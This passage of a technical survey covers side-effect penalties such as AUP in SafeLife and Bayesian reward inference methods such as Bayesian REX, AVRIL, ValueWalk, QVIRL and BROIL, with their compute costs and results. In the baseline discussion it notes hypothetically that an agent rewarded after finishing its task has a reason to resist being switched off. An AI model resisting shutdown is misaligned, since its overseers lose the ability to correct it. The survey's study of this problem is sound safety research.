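The gridworlds had at most a few boxes or vases. SafeLife is a much larger test, with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours and small disturbances can spread unpredictably. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the test, concluded that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to environments this large.

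*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent's task was to create grey cells in marked places or remove red ones. Its reward ignored the green cells, and the side-effect score measured how much their final arrangement differed from the one that would have resulted without the agent.

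Training lasted 5 million steps in most tasks. The agent moved at random for the first 100,000 steps and used its observations to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, in this case to a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, so nobody had to design one. The agent then spent 1 million steps learning a Q-function for this reward, and the remaining 3.9 million learning the task while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The first two phases took 22% of the training steps.

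Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one trained using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, with no penalty. They also tried a hand-set penalty on every cell that differed from its initial value.

| Task | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | Hand-set penalty, relative to AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | higher | 28% | less reward, similar side effects |
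| Remove red cells | similar | about 75% | less reward, far fewer side effects |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | lower | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Create grey cells, with cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward |

One run took 6 GPU-hours with PPO, 6 with the hand-set penalty and 8 with AUP. The hand-set penalty added almost no compute time, consistent with the count of lookups and subtractions, and AUP added a third. At 6 GPU-hours per planning solve, the chain of 10,500 solves would take 63,000 GPU-hours, or about seven years on one GPU.

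The hand-set penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks because only the agent changed anything in them, so penalising every change was close to penalising changes to the green cells. The penalty failed when new cells appeared at random, and AUP's extra 2 GPU-hours made the most difference there.

Some of the results in the table are less secure than they look. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same environments used for training. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28% as many, and its performance seemed to depend on which environments the program had generated. AUP also did worse with 4 or 8 auxiliary rewards, although more had helped in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. At a million training steps each, 8 auxiliary rewards would take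 more steps than the entire default run.

### Finding λ

These compute figures are all for one value of λ, and the designer rarely knows the right value in advance. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 in 2018, and eight from 0.3 to 1,000 in 2020. Trying eight values takes eight planning solves on a small grid, but on the largest Sokoban puzzle it takes eight training runs of 5.6 hours each, or about 45 hours. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues compared four final values of λ with 15 runs each, which took about 480 GPU-hours at 8 per run. They could have saved some of this time by reusing the auxiliary Q-functions, which don't depend on λ.

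The designer also needs a way to tell which value of λ worked best. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues chose λ using a performance score that included the side effects and was hidden from the agent. Such a score is available in a test environment, but a designer who could write one for the real task would have little need for the penalty. In 2020, they used the highest λ at which the agent still completed its task, a method that requires only the task reward.

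Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that lowering λ until the agent becomes useful can skip the right value. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that returns 10 with d = 2, take a careful route that returns 6 with d = 1, or stay put for 0. It takes the careful route only if λ is between 4 and 6. Krakovna and colleagues' grids have no λ value between 3 and 10. At 10 the robot stays put, and at 3 it takes the shortcut, so choosing the highest value at which it completes the task would select the shortcut. If the careful route had d = 2 and the shortcut d = 3, no value of λ would make the robot take the careful route.

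Recent experiments show similar trade-offs. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in a simulated navigation task, too high a penalty coefficient outweighed the reward and the policy failed to learn. In *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty with no reward for the outcome produced zero task success on every random seed. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalised language-model agents for doing favours that harmed an absent team. The share of favours that caused harm in its trap scenarios fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted favours less often, 70.5% of the time instead of 77.5%.

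*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the sweep with a rule that raises λ after harmful outcomes and lowers it after harmless ones. This requires someone to observe the harm and tolerate some of it while λ adjusts.

### What the designer still has to choose

Lindner and colleagues also question whether a penalty can be as independent of human values as it first appears. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The system may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more but harmless waste. Raising the penalty's weight λ doesn't help, because it only makes the plant produce less or shut down.

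A designer can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect which effects matter, but she is then specifying values again, with the same risk of error. Turner and colleagues' results with random auxiliary rewards suggest that she may not need to choose them carefully. However, in most of their tests the harm was the loss of something the agent couldn't restore, such as a crate's freedom to move or a pattern of cells. The toxic waste is harmful because of what people value, and a random reward contains little information about that.

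Lava can cause the same difficulty. If the robot's model treats lava as ground it can cross and leave, crossing puts no state permanently out of reach, so an undiscounted reachability penalty is zero. A cautious robot with a reward posterior can still avoid the lava. The penalty is more useful for the vase on the training map, where inverse reward design would have made the wrong inference.

The choice of baseline takes judgement too. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is dangerous for an agent driving a car on a motorway. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a related problem: if inaction leads to a crash, a driving agent pays no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In 2020 they argued that the baseline only represents what would happen by default, so that the agent isn't held responsible for those outcomes. This is reasonable for a robot passing a sushi bar, but less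 so for one already driving a car.

They also disagree about when an agent should undo its own effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind knocks over a vase unless the agent closes the door. A stepwise comparison penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. They therefore run the baseline from the start, and rely on the task reward to continue after the work is finished so that the agent doesn't undo it. Lindner and colleagues reply that such a reward could outweigh the side effects of obtaining it, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off.

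Side-effect penalties are also harder to use in environments where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, because almost every action there leads to a very different outcome from doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues expect the agent either to stop acting or, at a lower λ, to cause side effects that the penalty doesn't separate from harmless changes. The evidence from SafeLife is mixed. The AUP agent completed its tasks with fewer side effects than PPO, but it stopped moving entirely when Turner and colleagues raised λ well above their default.

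People do some of this work. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), domain experts and ethics specialists agree on the penalties in advance, using a scale of 1 to 3 in the main illustration. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could ask the designer for feedback when a penalty is high, especially if it conflicts with the task reward. The designer would then need to judge only the effects that arise in practice, though answering each question would take time.

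## Sampling rewards without solving the planning problem, 2019–2026

Side-effect penalties take far less computation than posterior sampling, mainly because the sampler has to plan for every candidate reward. Since 2019 researchers have found ways to avoid that planning. Some methods collect evidence that a sampler can score without computing optimal behaviour. Others start from Q-values and compute the reward from them. These methods finish in minutes or hours, but some only approximate the posterior, and a cautious planner needs the approximation to be accurate where rewards are low.

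### Preferences between trajectories

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, replaced the expert's actions with comparisons, in which someone looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. Their method is called Bayesian reward extrapolation, or Bayesian REX, and Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, developed it further. The probability that a person prefers trajectory τ_j to τ_i is

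P(τ_j preferred | R) = exp(β R(τ_j)) / [ exp(β R(τ_i)) + exp(β R(τ_j)) ]

where R(τ) is the total reward along a trajectory and β expresses confidence in the person's choices. The likelihood of all the choices is the product of these terms. In the older likelihood, the sampler had to know how well the expert could have done after each action she passed up. Here both alternatives are on record, so it only has to add up their rewards.

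When the reward function is a deep network, even summing the rewards along a trajectory is slow, because every frame of every trajectory has to go through the network again for each proposal. Brown and Niekum therefore train the network first, then freeze all but its last layer. The frozen layers turn a state s into a short feature vector φ(s), the reward is w·φ(s), and only w is uncertain. A trajectory's return is then w·Φ_τ, where Φ_τ is the sum of its feature vectors. The sampler computes these sums once and stores them.

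The Atari experiments used 64 features and 12 trajectories, which make 66 pairs. Scoring a proposal therefore takes 12 inner products, or 768 multiplications. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 reward functions in about 5 minutes on a laptop, without using its GPU. They estimate that ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than 10 hours of GPU training per sample, so 100,000 samples would take over a century.

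The main experiments used a chain of 200,000 steps, discarding the first 5,000 and keeping every 20th step after that, which left 9,750 samples. One policy was then trained on the mean reward and another on the most probable reward. The policy trained on the mean reward beat the best demonstration in all five games, scoring 391 in Breakout compared with 32 for the best demonstration.

Neither policy accounts for the spread of the posterior. Brown and colleagues used the spread only to check finished policies, and left safe policy optimisation to future work. The check takes little computation, since the agent estimates a policy's feature counts once and multiplies them by each sampled weight vector. Brown and colleagues reported the mean and the fifth percentile of the resulting returns. The fifth percentile is the value at risk from the section on linear programming.

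The check worked well in the game Beam Rider, where a policy that does nothing survives until the emulator times out after about 100,000 steps, with a score of 0. This policy had a higher mean predicted return than the best of four partly trained players (102.5 against 57.6), but a much lower fifth percentile (−1,557 against 31.5).

In Breakout the same check was misleading. The idle policy's fifth percentile was 1.0, slightly better than the weakest trained player's 0.5. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, far more than the others, but its fifth percentile was −370. Brown and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations, none of which got past 32 points, left open the possibility that only the lower bricks should be hit. They added one trajectory from the 401-point policy, ranked above the demonstrations, and one from the idle policy, ranked below them, then reran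 the chain. The fifth percentile rose to 289 for the 401-point policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one. This correction is practical only because the sampler is so fast.

The Breakout results were different in the 2019 version, where the idle policy scored −135 and the policy trained on the most probable reward scored 76. The features, the scaling of the weights and the length of the idle run all changed between versions, so the cause of the reversal isn't clear. The policy trained on the mean reward scored almost the same in both versions (392.5 and 390.7). The tail of this posterior seems much more sensitive to these changes than the mean.

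### What the last layer leaves out

All 9,750 samples share the same features. If the frozen layers give lava and dirt nearly the same feature vector, every sample gives them nearly the same reward. Planning cautiously over the samples will then not keep the robot off the lava, and nothing in the posterior would reveal the problem.

Brown and Niekum trained their features only to reproduce the rankings, and suspected overfitting in the games where the posterior ranked policies badly. The later version also trains the network to reconstruct a frame and to predict the next frame, the action taken between two frames, and the number of steps separating two frames. This should make the features richer, but they are still learned from the demonstrations, so they may not represent a hazard that no demonstration shows. Brown and colleagues list detecting missing features as future work.

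Scaling the weights also restricts the tail. Comparisons don't fix the overall size of the reward, so the sampler keeps every weight vector at length 1. The reward in a state therefore cannot fall below minus the length of its feature vector. A sample that puts most of its weight on punishing lava has little left for the features that explain the rankings, which lowers its likelihood. Alice's robot had independent weights, so lava could be disastrous without changing anything else.

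It is also unclear how many independent samples the chain contains. In most games, each proposal moves each of the 64 weights by about 0.005. If the rankings did not constrain the weights at all, a walk with steps this small would need roughly 1,250 steps to lose most of its correlation with its starting point, and the 195,000 steps after burn-in would be worth about 80 independent draws. Plots of three weights in the 2019 version appear to show faster mixing, but weights that the rankings do not constrain are the slowest to explore and matter most for the worst case. A chain ten times as long would be an easy remedy and would take less than two hours.

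Rankings can also be poor evidence when there are few of them. On random 6-by-6 grids, Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which learned from optimal demonstrations, with their own method, Bayesian REX, which learned from the same number of random trajectories ranked by the true reward. With two trajectories each, Bayesian REX had only one comparison to learn from, and its average shortfall from optimal return was 1.779, against 0.044 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. With ten or more, the shortfalls were about equal.

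### From Q-values back to rewards

Many designers have demonstrations and no rankings. The other methods keep the original likelihood, in which the expert's choices depend on the Q-values, and reverse the order of computation. They use the inverse Bellman equation:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s,a,s′) max_b Q(s′,b)

Once the Q-values are known, the equation gives each reward with one subtraction and a weighted sum. Computing Q-values from rewards is harder because the agent has to solve the planning problem, which is the same equation with Q on both sides and a maximum over actions.

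A small invented example has two states and γ = 0.9. In state 2 the only action is to stay, with a Q-value of 20. In state 1 the robot can move to state 2, with a Q-value of 18, or stay, with a Q-value of 15.2. The three rewards follow at once:

- staying in state 2: 20 − 0.9 × 20 = 2
- moving from state 1 to state 2: 18 − 0.9 × 20 = 0
- staying in state 1: 15.2 − 0.9 × 18 = −1

Suppose the robot has the rewards 2, 0 and −1 and must compute the Q-values. Value iteration starting from zero estimates the value of state 2 as 2, then 3.8, then 5.42, and takes 51 sweeps to come within 0.1 of the true value of 20. Computing the rewards from the Q-values takes about as much work as one sweep.

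Chan and van der Schaar used this relation in AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning), which doesn't sample at all. It relies on variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions and adjusts its parameters until it is as close as possible to the posterior. One network outputs a mean and variance for the reward, giving a normal distribution q, and a second network outputs Q-values. Training maximises the sum, over the expert's recorded steps, of

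log P(a | s,Q) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q( Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′) )

The first term favours Q-values that predict the expert's actions. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The third links the networks by requiring the reward implied by the Q-values to be probable under q.

AVRIL trains both networks at the same time, without a planner, a simulator or a Markov chain. Chan and van der Schaar estimate that it is faster than Markov chain methods by a factor of roughly the number of samples those methods would need. They tested it on intensive-care records, where it learned when doctors put patients on a ventilator or gave them antibiotics.

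They also call the joint training "theoretically suspect", because a set of Q-values belongs to one reward function and cannot reflect a distribution over reward functions. For a state the expert visited, with a standard normal prior and a reward distribution centred on the implied reward, the last two terms of the formula are largest when the variance is 1 − λ. The uncertainty therefore depends on λ, a constant the designer chose, and is the same after one demonstration as after a thousand.

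The demonstrations do not change AVRIL's reward posterior in states the expert never visited. One experiment in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a 3-by-3 grid in which the expert walks around an obstacle with a reward of −30. The detour is good evidence that the obstacle is bad, but AVRIL's posterior gave it about the same reward as most other cells. A version of AVRIL with access to the transition probabilities gave the obstacle a lower reward.

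### Walking through Q-values

The same paper introduced ValueWalk, a Markov chain sampler that proposes Q-values instead of rewards. For each proposal, it computes the rewards with the inverse Bellman equation, then multiplies the prior on the rewards by the likelihood computed from the Q-values. Because the prior is over rewards but the chain samples Q-values, the sampler must also multiply by a determinant, det(I − γP̄), where P̄ contains the transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the best actions. On the hundred-cell grid, computing this determinant directly takes about 21 million multiplications, more than solving the planning problem. But the sampler can reuse the determinant until the best actions change, and in practice omitting it did not significantly change the samples.

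Every step of the calculation has a gradient, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to propose distant rewards that are still plausible. The table gives seconds per effective sample, a measure that corrects for the correlation between successive samples. The middle row is the original sampler, PolicyWalk, with Hamiltonian proposals added.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
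|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk, Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, better proposals made the sampler 13 times faster, and working from Q-values made it another 24 times faster. At these rates, PolicyWalk would take 137 hours to produce 2,000 effective samples, and ValueWalk would take 26 minutes. The two methods' samples did not differ significantly on the smallest grid, so ValueWalk loses no accuracy when the states and transitions are known.

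The method is more limited in continuous environments, where a network has to represent the Q-values and the sampler recovers the reward only at chosen points. The experiments on three control tasks used only the transitions in the demonstrations, so the method, like AVRIL, had no data on places the expert avoided. Sampling took between 2 and 19 hours, mostly on a GPU, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

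### A distribution over Q-values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, QVIRL, trains a network by gradient descent, as AVRIL does, but the network describes a distribution over Q-values instead of a single set.

For each state-action pair, the network outputs a mean, a standard deviation σ, and a short vector e that represents the pair. The Q-values of any collection of pairs then follow a joint normal distribution, and the covariance of two Q-values is σσ′k(e,e′). The function k is 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Adding the same amount to every Q-value does not change the probability of the expert's choices, so demonstrations determine the differences between Q-values much more precisely than their overall level. A model without covariances could not represent this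 difference in precision.

The inverse Bellman equation turns this into a distribution over rewards, but it contains a maximum of several normal variables, which isn't normal. QVIRL approximates it with Clark's 1961 method, which takes the variables two at a time and replaces each maximum with a normal variable of the same mean and variance. The reward is then a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal too, and its mean and variance have explicit formulas.

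The likelihood needs another approximation, because the probability of an action now has to be averaged over the uncertain Q-values:

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_b exp( −β(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + 3β²v_ab/π²) )

Here μ_a is the mean Q-value of action a, and v_ab is the variance of the difference between the Q-values of a and b. Uncertainty about the Q-values makes the prediction less decisive. For example, if there are two actions, β = 2, and their mean Q-values differ by 1, the action with the higher mean has a probability of 88% when the Q-values are certain and 70% when their difference has a standard deviation of 2.

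Training adjusts the network to make the expert's actions probable while keeping the reward distribution close to the prior. On a known grid, the comparison with the prior covers every state, including those the expert never visited. Outside the Atari experiments, training took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core.

Once trained, the model can produce independent reward samples with no burn-in. The scenario bounds discussed earlier require about 6,300 independent samples to keep violations below 1% in a program with 51 variables. Drawing that many from a joint normal distribution over 100 cells takes about 32 million multiplications, equivalent to five planning solves. However, the resulting guarantee would apply to the normal distribution, and would hold for the true posterior only to the extent that the two distributions agree in the tail.

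### A test against reference samples

Bajgar and colleagues tested the agreement on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. A simulated expert gave five demonstrations of five steps on each grid, so at least 39 of the 64 cells had no data. The reference was 5,000 ValueWalk samples per grid. They gave AVRIL the transition probabilities, to make the comparison fairer, and the value of λ that worked best on ten other grids.

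A well-calibrated method's 90% intervals should contain the true reward 90% of the time. ValueWalk's intervals contained it 88.8% of the time, QVIRL's 90.1%, and AVRIL's only 52.1%. QVIRL was also closer than AVRIL to the reference samples on the reward scale, with an average distance of 0.49 compared with 1.70.

The interval test is easier than it looks because the program drew the true rewards from the same normal distribution, with a mean of −1, that the methods used as their prior. An agent that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have been right 90% of the time. The average log-density of the true reward was only slightly higher for ValueWalk (−2.43) and QVIRL (−2.44) than it would be for the prior alone (−2.52, taking its stated spread of 3 as a standard deviation). The methods also used the exact value of the expert's rationality. AVRIL failed under the same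 conditions, so the test does expose overconfidence, but it gives little evidence about how QVIRL would perform with a wrong prior.

### Does the bad tail survive?

The intervals also describe one cell at a time, while a cautious planner must evaluate the return of a whole route under the worst rewards. Bajgar and colleagues tested planning more directly by extracting two policies from each posterior. One maximises the mean return, and the other maximises the conditional value at risk, here the average return over the worst 10% of rewards. They scored all the policies on the reference samples, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best policy for the true reward gets 100.

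| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average over the reference posterior | Average over its worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

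In the worst tenth, QVIRL's cautious policy scored 49.7 and ValueWalk's scored 62.1. Bajgar and colleagues take this as a sign that QVIRL reproduces the tail less accurately than the mean. ValueWalk has an advantage because its policy is optimised for the same posterior used for scoring, so 62.1 is close to the best possible result.

Switching from the mean to CVaR lowered QVIRL's average return by 16.8 points and raised its return in the worst tenth by 0.7, a gain well within the margin of error. The same switch lowered ValueWalk's average return by 4.4 points and raised its return in the worst tenth by 2.2. QVIRL's CVaR policy seems to have avoided many dangers that aren't in the reference posterior, while missing some that are. A designer with only the QVIRL posterior would have done about as well in the worst tenth, and much better on average, by planning with the mean reward.

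Even ValueWalk's gain is small, possibly because the prior gives an unfamiliar cell a mean reward of −1, which already discourages a planner that uses only the mean from entering it. AVRIL benefited most from caution, improving on every measure, but it started from a policy that did worse than random.

The normal distribution is one likely source of the error. Suppose a cell has a reward of −10 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. Its mean is −0.5 and its standard deviation is 2.18. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has an average of −5 over its worst 5%, whereas the true average is −10. Real posteriors can also be skewed toward low values. On a 3-by-3 grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that many of the reference distributions had a longer tail on the low side, and that the rewards were further from normal than the state values. They suggest transforming the normal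 distribution to allow for skew, but they don't test this.

Variational inference can also miss the tail of the posterior because of the objective it minimises. AVRIL starts from the divergence KL(q ‖ posterior), which averages the log-ratio of the two densities over draws from q, and QVIRL's objective is similar. Rewards to which q gives no probability never enter this average. If q left out the worst 10% of the posterior and matched the rest perfectly, the divergence would be only log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, even though a CVaR planner at the 10% level depends entirely on the part left out.

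### Beyond gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues report no risk-averse policy outside gridworlds. Their only other cautious plan is also on a small grid, where a robot can take a short cut through one cell of unknown reward. Under the mean reward, the short cut has a Q-value of 8.0 and the detour 5.2. When the planner subtracts two standard deviations from the unknown reward, the short cut's Q-value falls to 2.7 and the robot takes the detour. In Lunar Lander, they used a measure of risk to choose which demonstrations to request, which worked much better than choosing at random, but the policy still maximized the mean reward.

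QVIRL's largest test was on two Atari games, with 20 expert trajectories for each. It learned directly from pixels and trained the whole network. Bajgar and colleagues describe it as the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to do so, which holds only if we exclude Bayesian REX, which uses rankings and pretrained features. The strongest competitor, IQ-Learn, learns a single set of Q-values and gives no posterior.

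| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's actions | 19.1 | 597 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 |

Training QVIRL took about 90 minutes on one GPU for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders. Both times are shorter than the 10 hours that Brown and colleagues gave for a single sample with the old method, although the hardware and games differ. QVIRL therefore provides a distribution over rewards with roughly the computation needed to solve one planning problem, and with little loss in score.

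Nobody has a reference posterior for these games, so the scores can't be used to check the tail. The designer also has more influence over the tail in these games than on the grids. Training on batches of frames introduces a weight on the prior that Bayes' rule no longer determines, and this weight affects the posterior's width. Far from the demonstrations, the spread comes mainly from the prior. For Atari, the prior compares two screens by their image patches, motion, coarse brightness and raw pixels, and Bajgar and colleagues set the importance of each by hand for each game.

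## Softer robustness and larger problems, 2020–2026

A maximin plan can depend on a single posterior sample, so a different set of samples could produce a different plan. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the returns over the worst few per cent of the samples, so each sample matters less. In 2020 Brown and colleagues used CVaR as the basis of Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), a planner that also lets the designer balance caution against average return.

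### CVaR as a linear objective

Let q be the size of the tail, for example 0.05 for the worst 5% of the posterior. (Brown and colleagues write this as 1 − α.) The obvious way to compute CVaR is to sort the N returns and average the lowest ones. A linear program can't do that directly, because the order of the samples depends on the policy, which the program has yet to choose. BROIL uses an equivalent definition that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

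CVaR(X) = max over σ of [ σ − (1/q) E[(σ − X)₊] ]

Here X is the policy's return under a random posterior sample, and (y)₊ is y when y is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold σ by 1 adds 1 to the first term but also adds 1 to the shortfall of every sample already below σ. The increase is worthwhile until a fraction q of the posterior lies below σ.

In the first section's example, crossing the unknown terrain returned −2, −4 or −12 under three equally likely samples. Averaging the worst two of the three means setting q to 2/3. With σ at −4, only the −12 sample falls below σ, by 8, and the formula gives −4 − 1.5 × 8/3 = −8. Setting σ to −12 gives −12, and setting it to 0 gives −9. The maximum, −8, is the average of −4 and −12. The formula also works when the tail doesn't contain a whole number of samples. At q = 1/2, the tail contains all of the −12 sample and half of the −4 sample,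 and the formula gives −9.33.

CVaR is also the policy's lowest average return over all reweightings of the samples that give no sample more than 1/q times its posterior probability. At q = 0.05, a sample can have up to 20 times its posterior probability. Maximin planning has no such limit and can put all the weight on one sample. Planning with the mean corresponds to q = 1, where every sample keeps its posterior probability.

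BROIL maximises a mixture of the average and the tail:

λ E[ρ(π,R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR[ρ(π,R)]

Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the weight on a side-effect penalty. The robot plans with the mean reward at λ = 1 and considers only the tail at λ = 0.

In the fork with two routes, route A returns 8 and −4 under two equally likely rewards, and route B returns 2 and 6. When q is at most 1/2, the tail is the worse of the two rewards. For any λ below 0.75, the robot takes route A a quarter of the time, as it did under maximin planning, and gets 3.5 under both rewards. Above 0.75, it always takes route B, which averages 4 but guarantees only 2. At exactly 0.75, the total weight on reward 1 is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and the two routes tie. Small changes in λ therefore usually leave the plan unchanged, but can change it substantially when they cross such a threshold.

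### The BROIL program

To make the objective linear, BROIL adds one variable z_i per sample for the shortfall below the threshold. With r̄ as the mean reward, the program is

maximise λ r̄·u + (1 − λ)( σ − (1/(qN)) Σ z_i )

subject to z_i ≥ σ − r_i·u for every sample i

Σ_a (I − γP_aᵀ) u_a = p₀

u ≥ 0, z ≥ 0

The solver has no reason to make z_i larger than it must be, so each one settles at the actual shortfall, or at zero. (The version in the paper's appendix has a plus sign in front of the z term. This must be a misprint, since the solver could then improve the objective for ever by raising z.)

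The CVaR program has SA + N + 1 variables and S + N constraints, not counting sign constraints. On the hundred-cell grid with four moves and 2,000 samples, that is 2,401 variables and 2,100 constraints. The maximin program has the same number of constraints but only 401 variables. The reward rows, which take most of the storage, are the same in both, so replacing the minimum with CVaR adds little to the size of the problem.

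Brown and colleagues first tried BROIL on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state the operator can replace parts, at a fairly predictable cost, or do nothing, which is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially for an old machine. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set q to 0.01, so the tail held 20 samples. At λ = 1 the policy never replaced any parts. At λ = 0 it always replaced them in the last state and sometimes in the second and third. Policies at intermediate values of λ gave up a small amount of average return for much better returns in the tail.

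A second test used a grid of white and red cells, with a single demonstration that kept to the white ones. The result depended on the zero point, as in inverse reward design. When BROIL optimized only the tail of the return, the robot took a short cut through a red cell, because some samples penalized white cells nearly as much as red ones and the short cut crossed fewer cells. When BROIL optimized the return minus the demonstrator's return under the same sample, the robot avoided red cells completely. The second version requires no extra planning, because the demonstrator's feature counts come directly from the recorded trajectory.

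In this test, BROIL beat an adaptation of Syed and colleagues' linear program on both average and tail performance. The comparison favours BROIL because Brown and colleagues scored the policies on the posterior that BROIL had optimised for, while the other program optimised for the worst case over all rewards of a limited size, however implausible.

### Minutes on a laptop, after the sampling

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Supplementary Materials for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, timed the program on a laptop with a standard solver from the Python library SciPy. A 60-by-60 grid (3,600 states) took 119 seconds on average. They contrast this with the 2 hours that a 2015 method by Chow, Tamar and colleagues needed on a grid of similar size. But that method solves a different problem, guarding against unlucky outcomes when the reward is known.

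They also enlarged the machine problem in two ways. One series went up to 5,000 states with 200 rewards, and no run took much more than 300 seconds. The other went up to 5,000 rewards with only 100 states, and no run took much more than 400 seconds. The similar times make sense because the largest programs are similar in size. With two actions per state, the largest has 5,200 constraints in the first series and 5,100 in the second. An ordinary planning solve with 100 states takes a tiny fraction of a second, so nearly all the time in the second series must come from the rewards. Extra rewards therefore added substantial computation here, unlike in Syed and colleagues' experiments.

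These times exclude drawing the samples. For the demonstration experiment, Brown and colleagues drew their 2,000 samples with the original Markov chain sampler, using the same settings as the 10,500-solve chain in earlier sections. On the 3,600-state grid with γ = 0.95, each solve takes about 7.9 billion operations if the transitions are dense, so the chain takes 23 hours at a billion operations per second. If each move leads to a single cell and the planner uses this, the chain takes 23 seconds, and the linear program takes longer than the sampling.

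Brown and colleagues write that BROIL "easily scales to much larger problems". They also write in their conclusion that posteriors are hard to obtain for complex control tasks because Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning typically solves a decision problem in its inner loop. The first statement is reasonable for the linear program, which can handle thousands of states, and the second is reasonable for the sampler. Sampling is fast enough on a grid with simple transitions, but it takes far too long when each solve is a full training run, however fast the linear program is afterwards.

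Brown and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, where reviewers weren't fully convinced that it scaled either. One thought the method probably did scale well, but complained that readers had to guess this from their general knowledge of linear programming. This reviewer also didn't accept slow inference as a reason for leaving out a large test, because the planner could have been tested on a large problem with a hand-written prior. Another pointed out that the number of occupancy variables becomes huge in a large state space. A third asked how errors in the Markov chain would affect the plan, and the published experiments don't show this.

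### Following the tail with a policy gradient

BROIL needs one occupancy variable for every state-action pair. In CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, four continuous numbers describe the state. Dividing each into 100 intervals gives 100 million states, and with two actions the program would have 200 million occupancy variables. BROIL's flow equations also need the transition probabilities, which a robot that learns by trial and error doesn't have.

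Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, keep the BROIL objective and replace the linear program with reinforcement learning. The policy is now a neural network with parameters θ. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score these trajectories under all N sampled rewards, and average the scores to estimate the policy's return v_i under each sample.
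3. Find the threshold σ by trying each of v₁, …, v_N in the CVaR formula and keeping the best.
4. Change θ to make actions more likely if they turned out well under the mean reward and under the samples in the tail.

The third step needs to try only N values because the formula, as a function of σ, consists of straight segments that meet at the values v_i, so its maximum must be at one of them. Even a naive search takes about N² operations, or 4 million for 2,000 samples, and a search that sorts the returns first takes far fewer.

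The last step multiplies the usual policy-gradient term for each action by

w_t = Σ_i P(r_i) Φ_i,t ( λ + (1 − λ)/q if v_i ≤ σ, or λ otherwise )

where Φ_i,t measures how well things went from step t under sample i. An ordinary policy-gradient method uses a single Φ. CVaR has kinks, at policies where two samples swap places in the ranking, so it has no gradient there. Javed and colleagues follow a subgradient, a slope that is valid on one side of the kink.

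This takes N reward evaluations per step of experience but no additional experience. Javed and colleagues consider this worthwhile because collecting data is often the slowest part of reinforcement learning. In one of their tests, training took 200,000 steps with 20 samples, which required 4 million reward evaluations. With three features per reward, that is about 12 million multiplications, as many as two planning solves on the hundred-cell grid. If each sample were a separate neural network, the same training would require 4 million forward passes.

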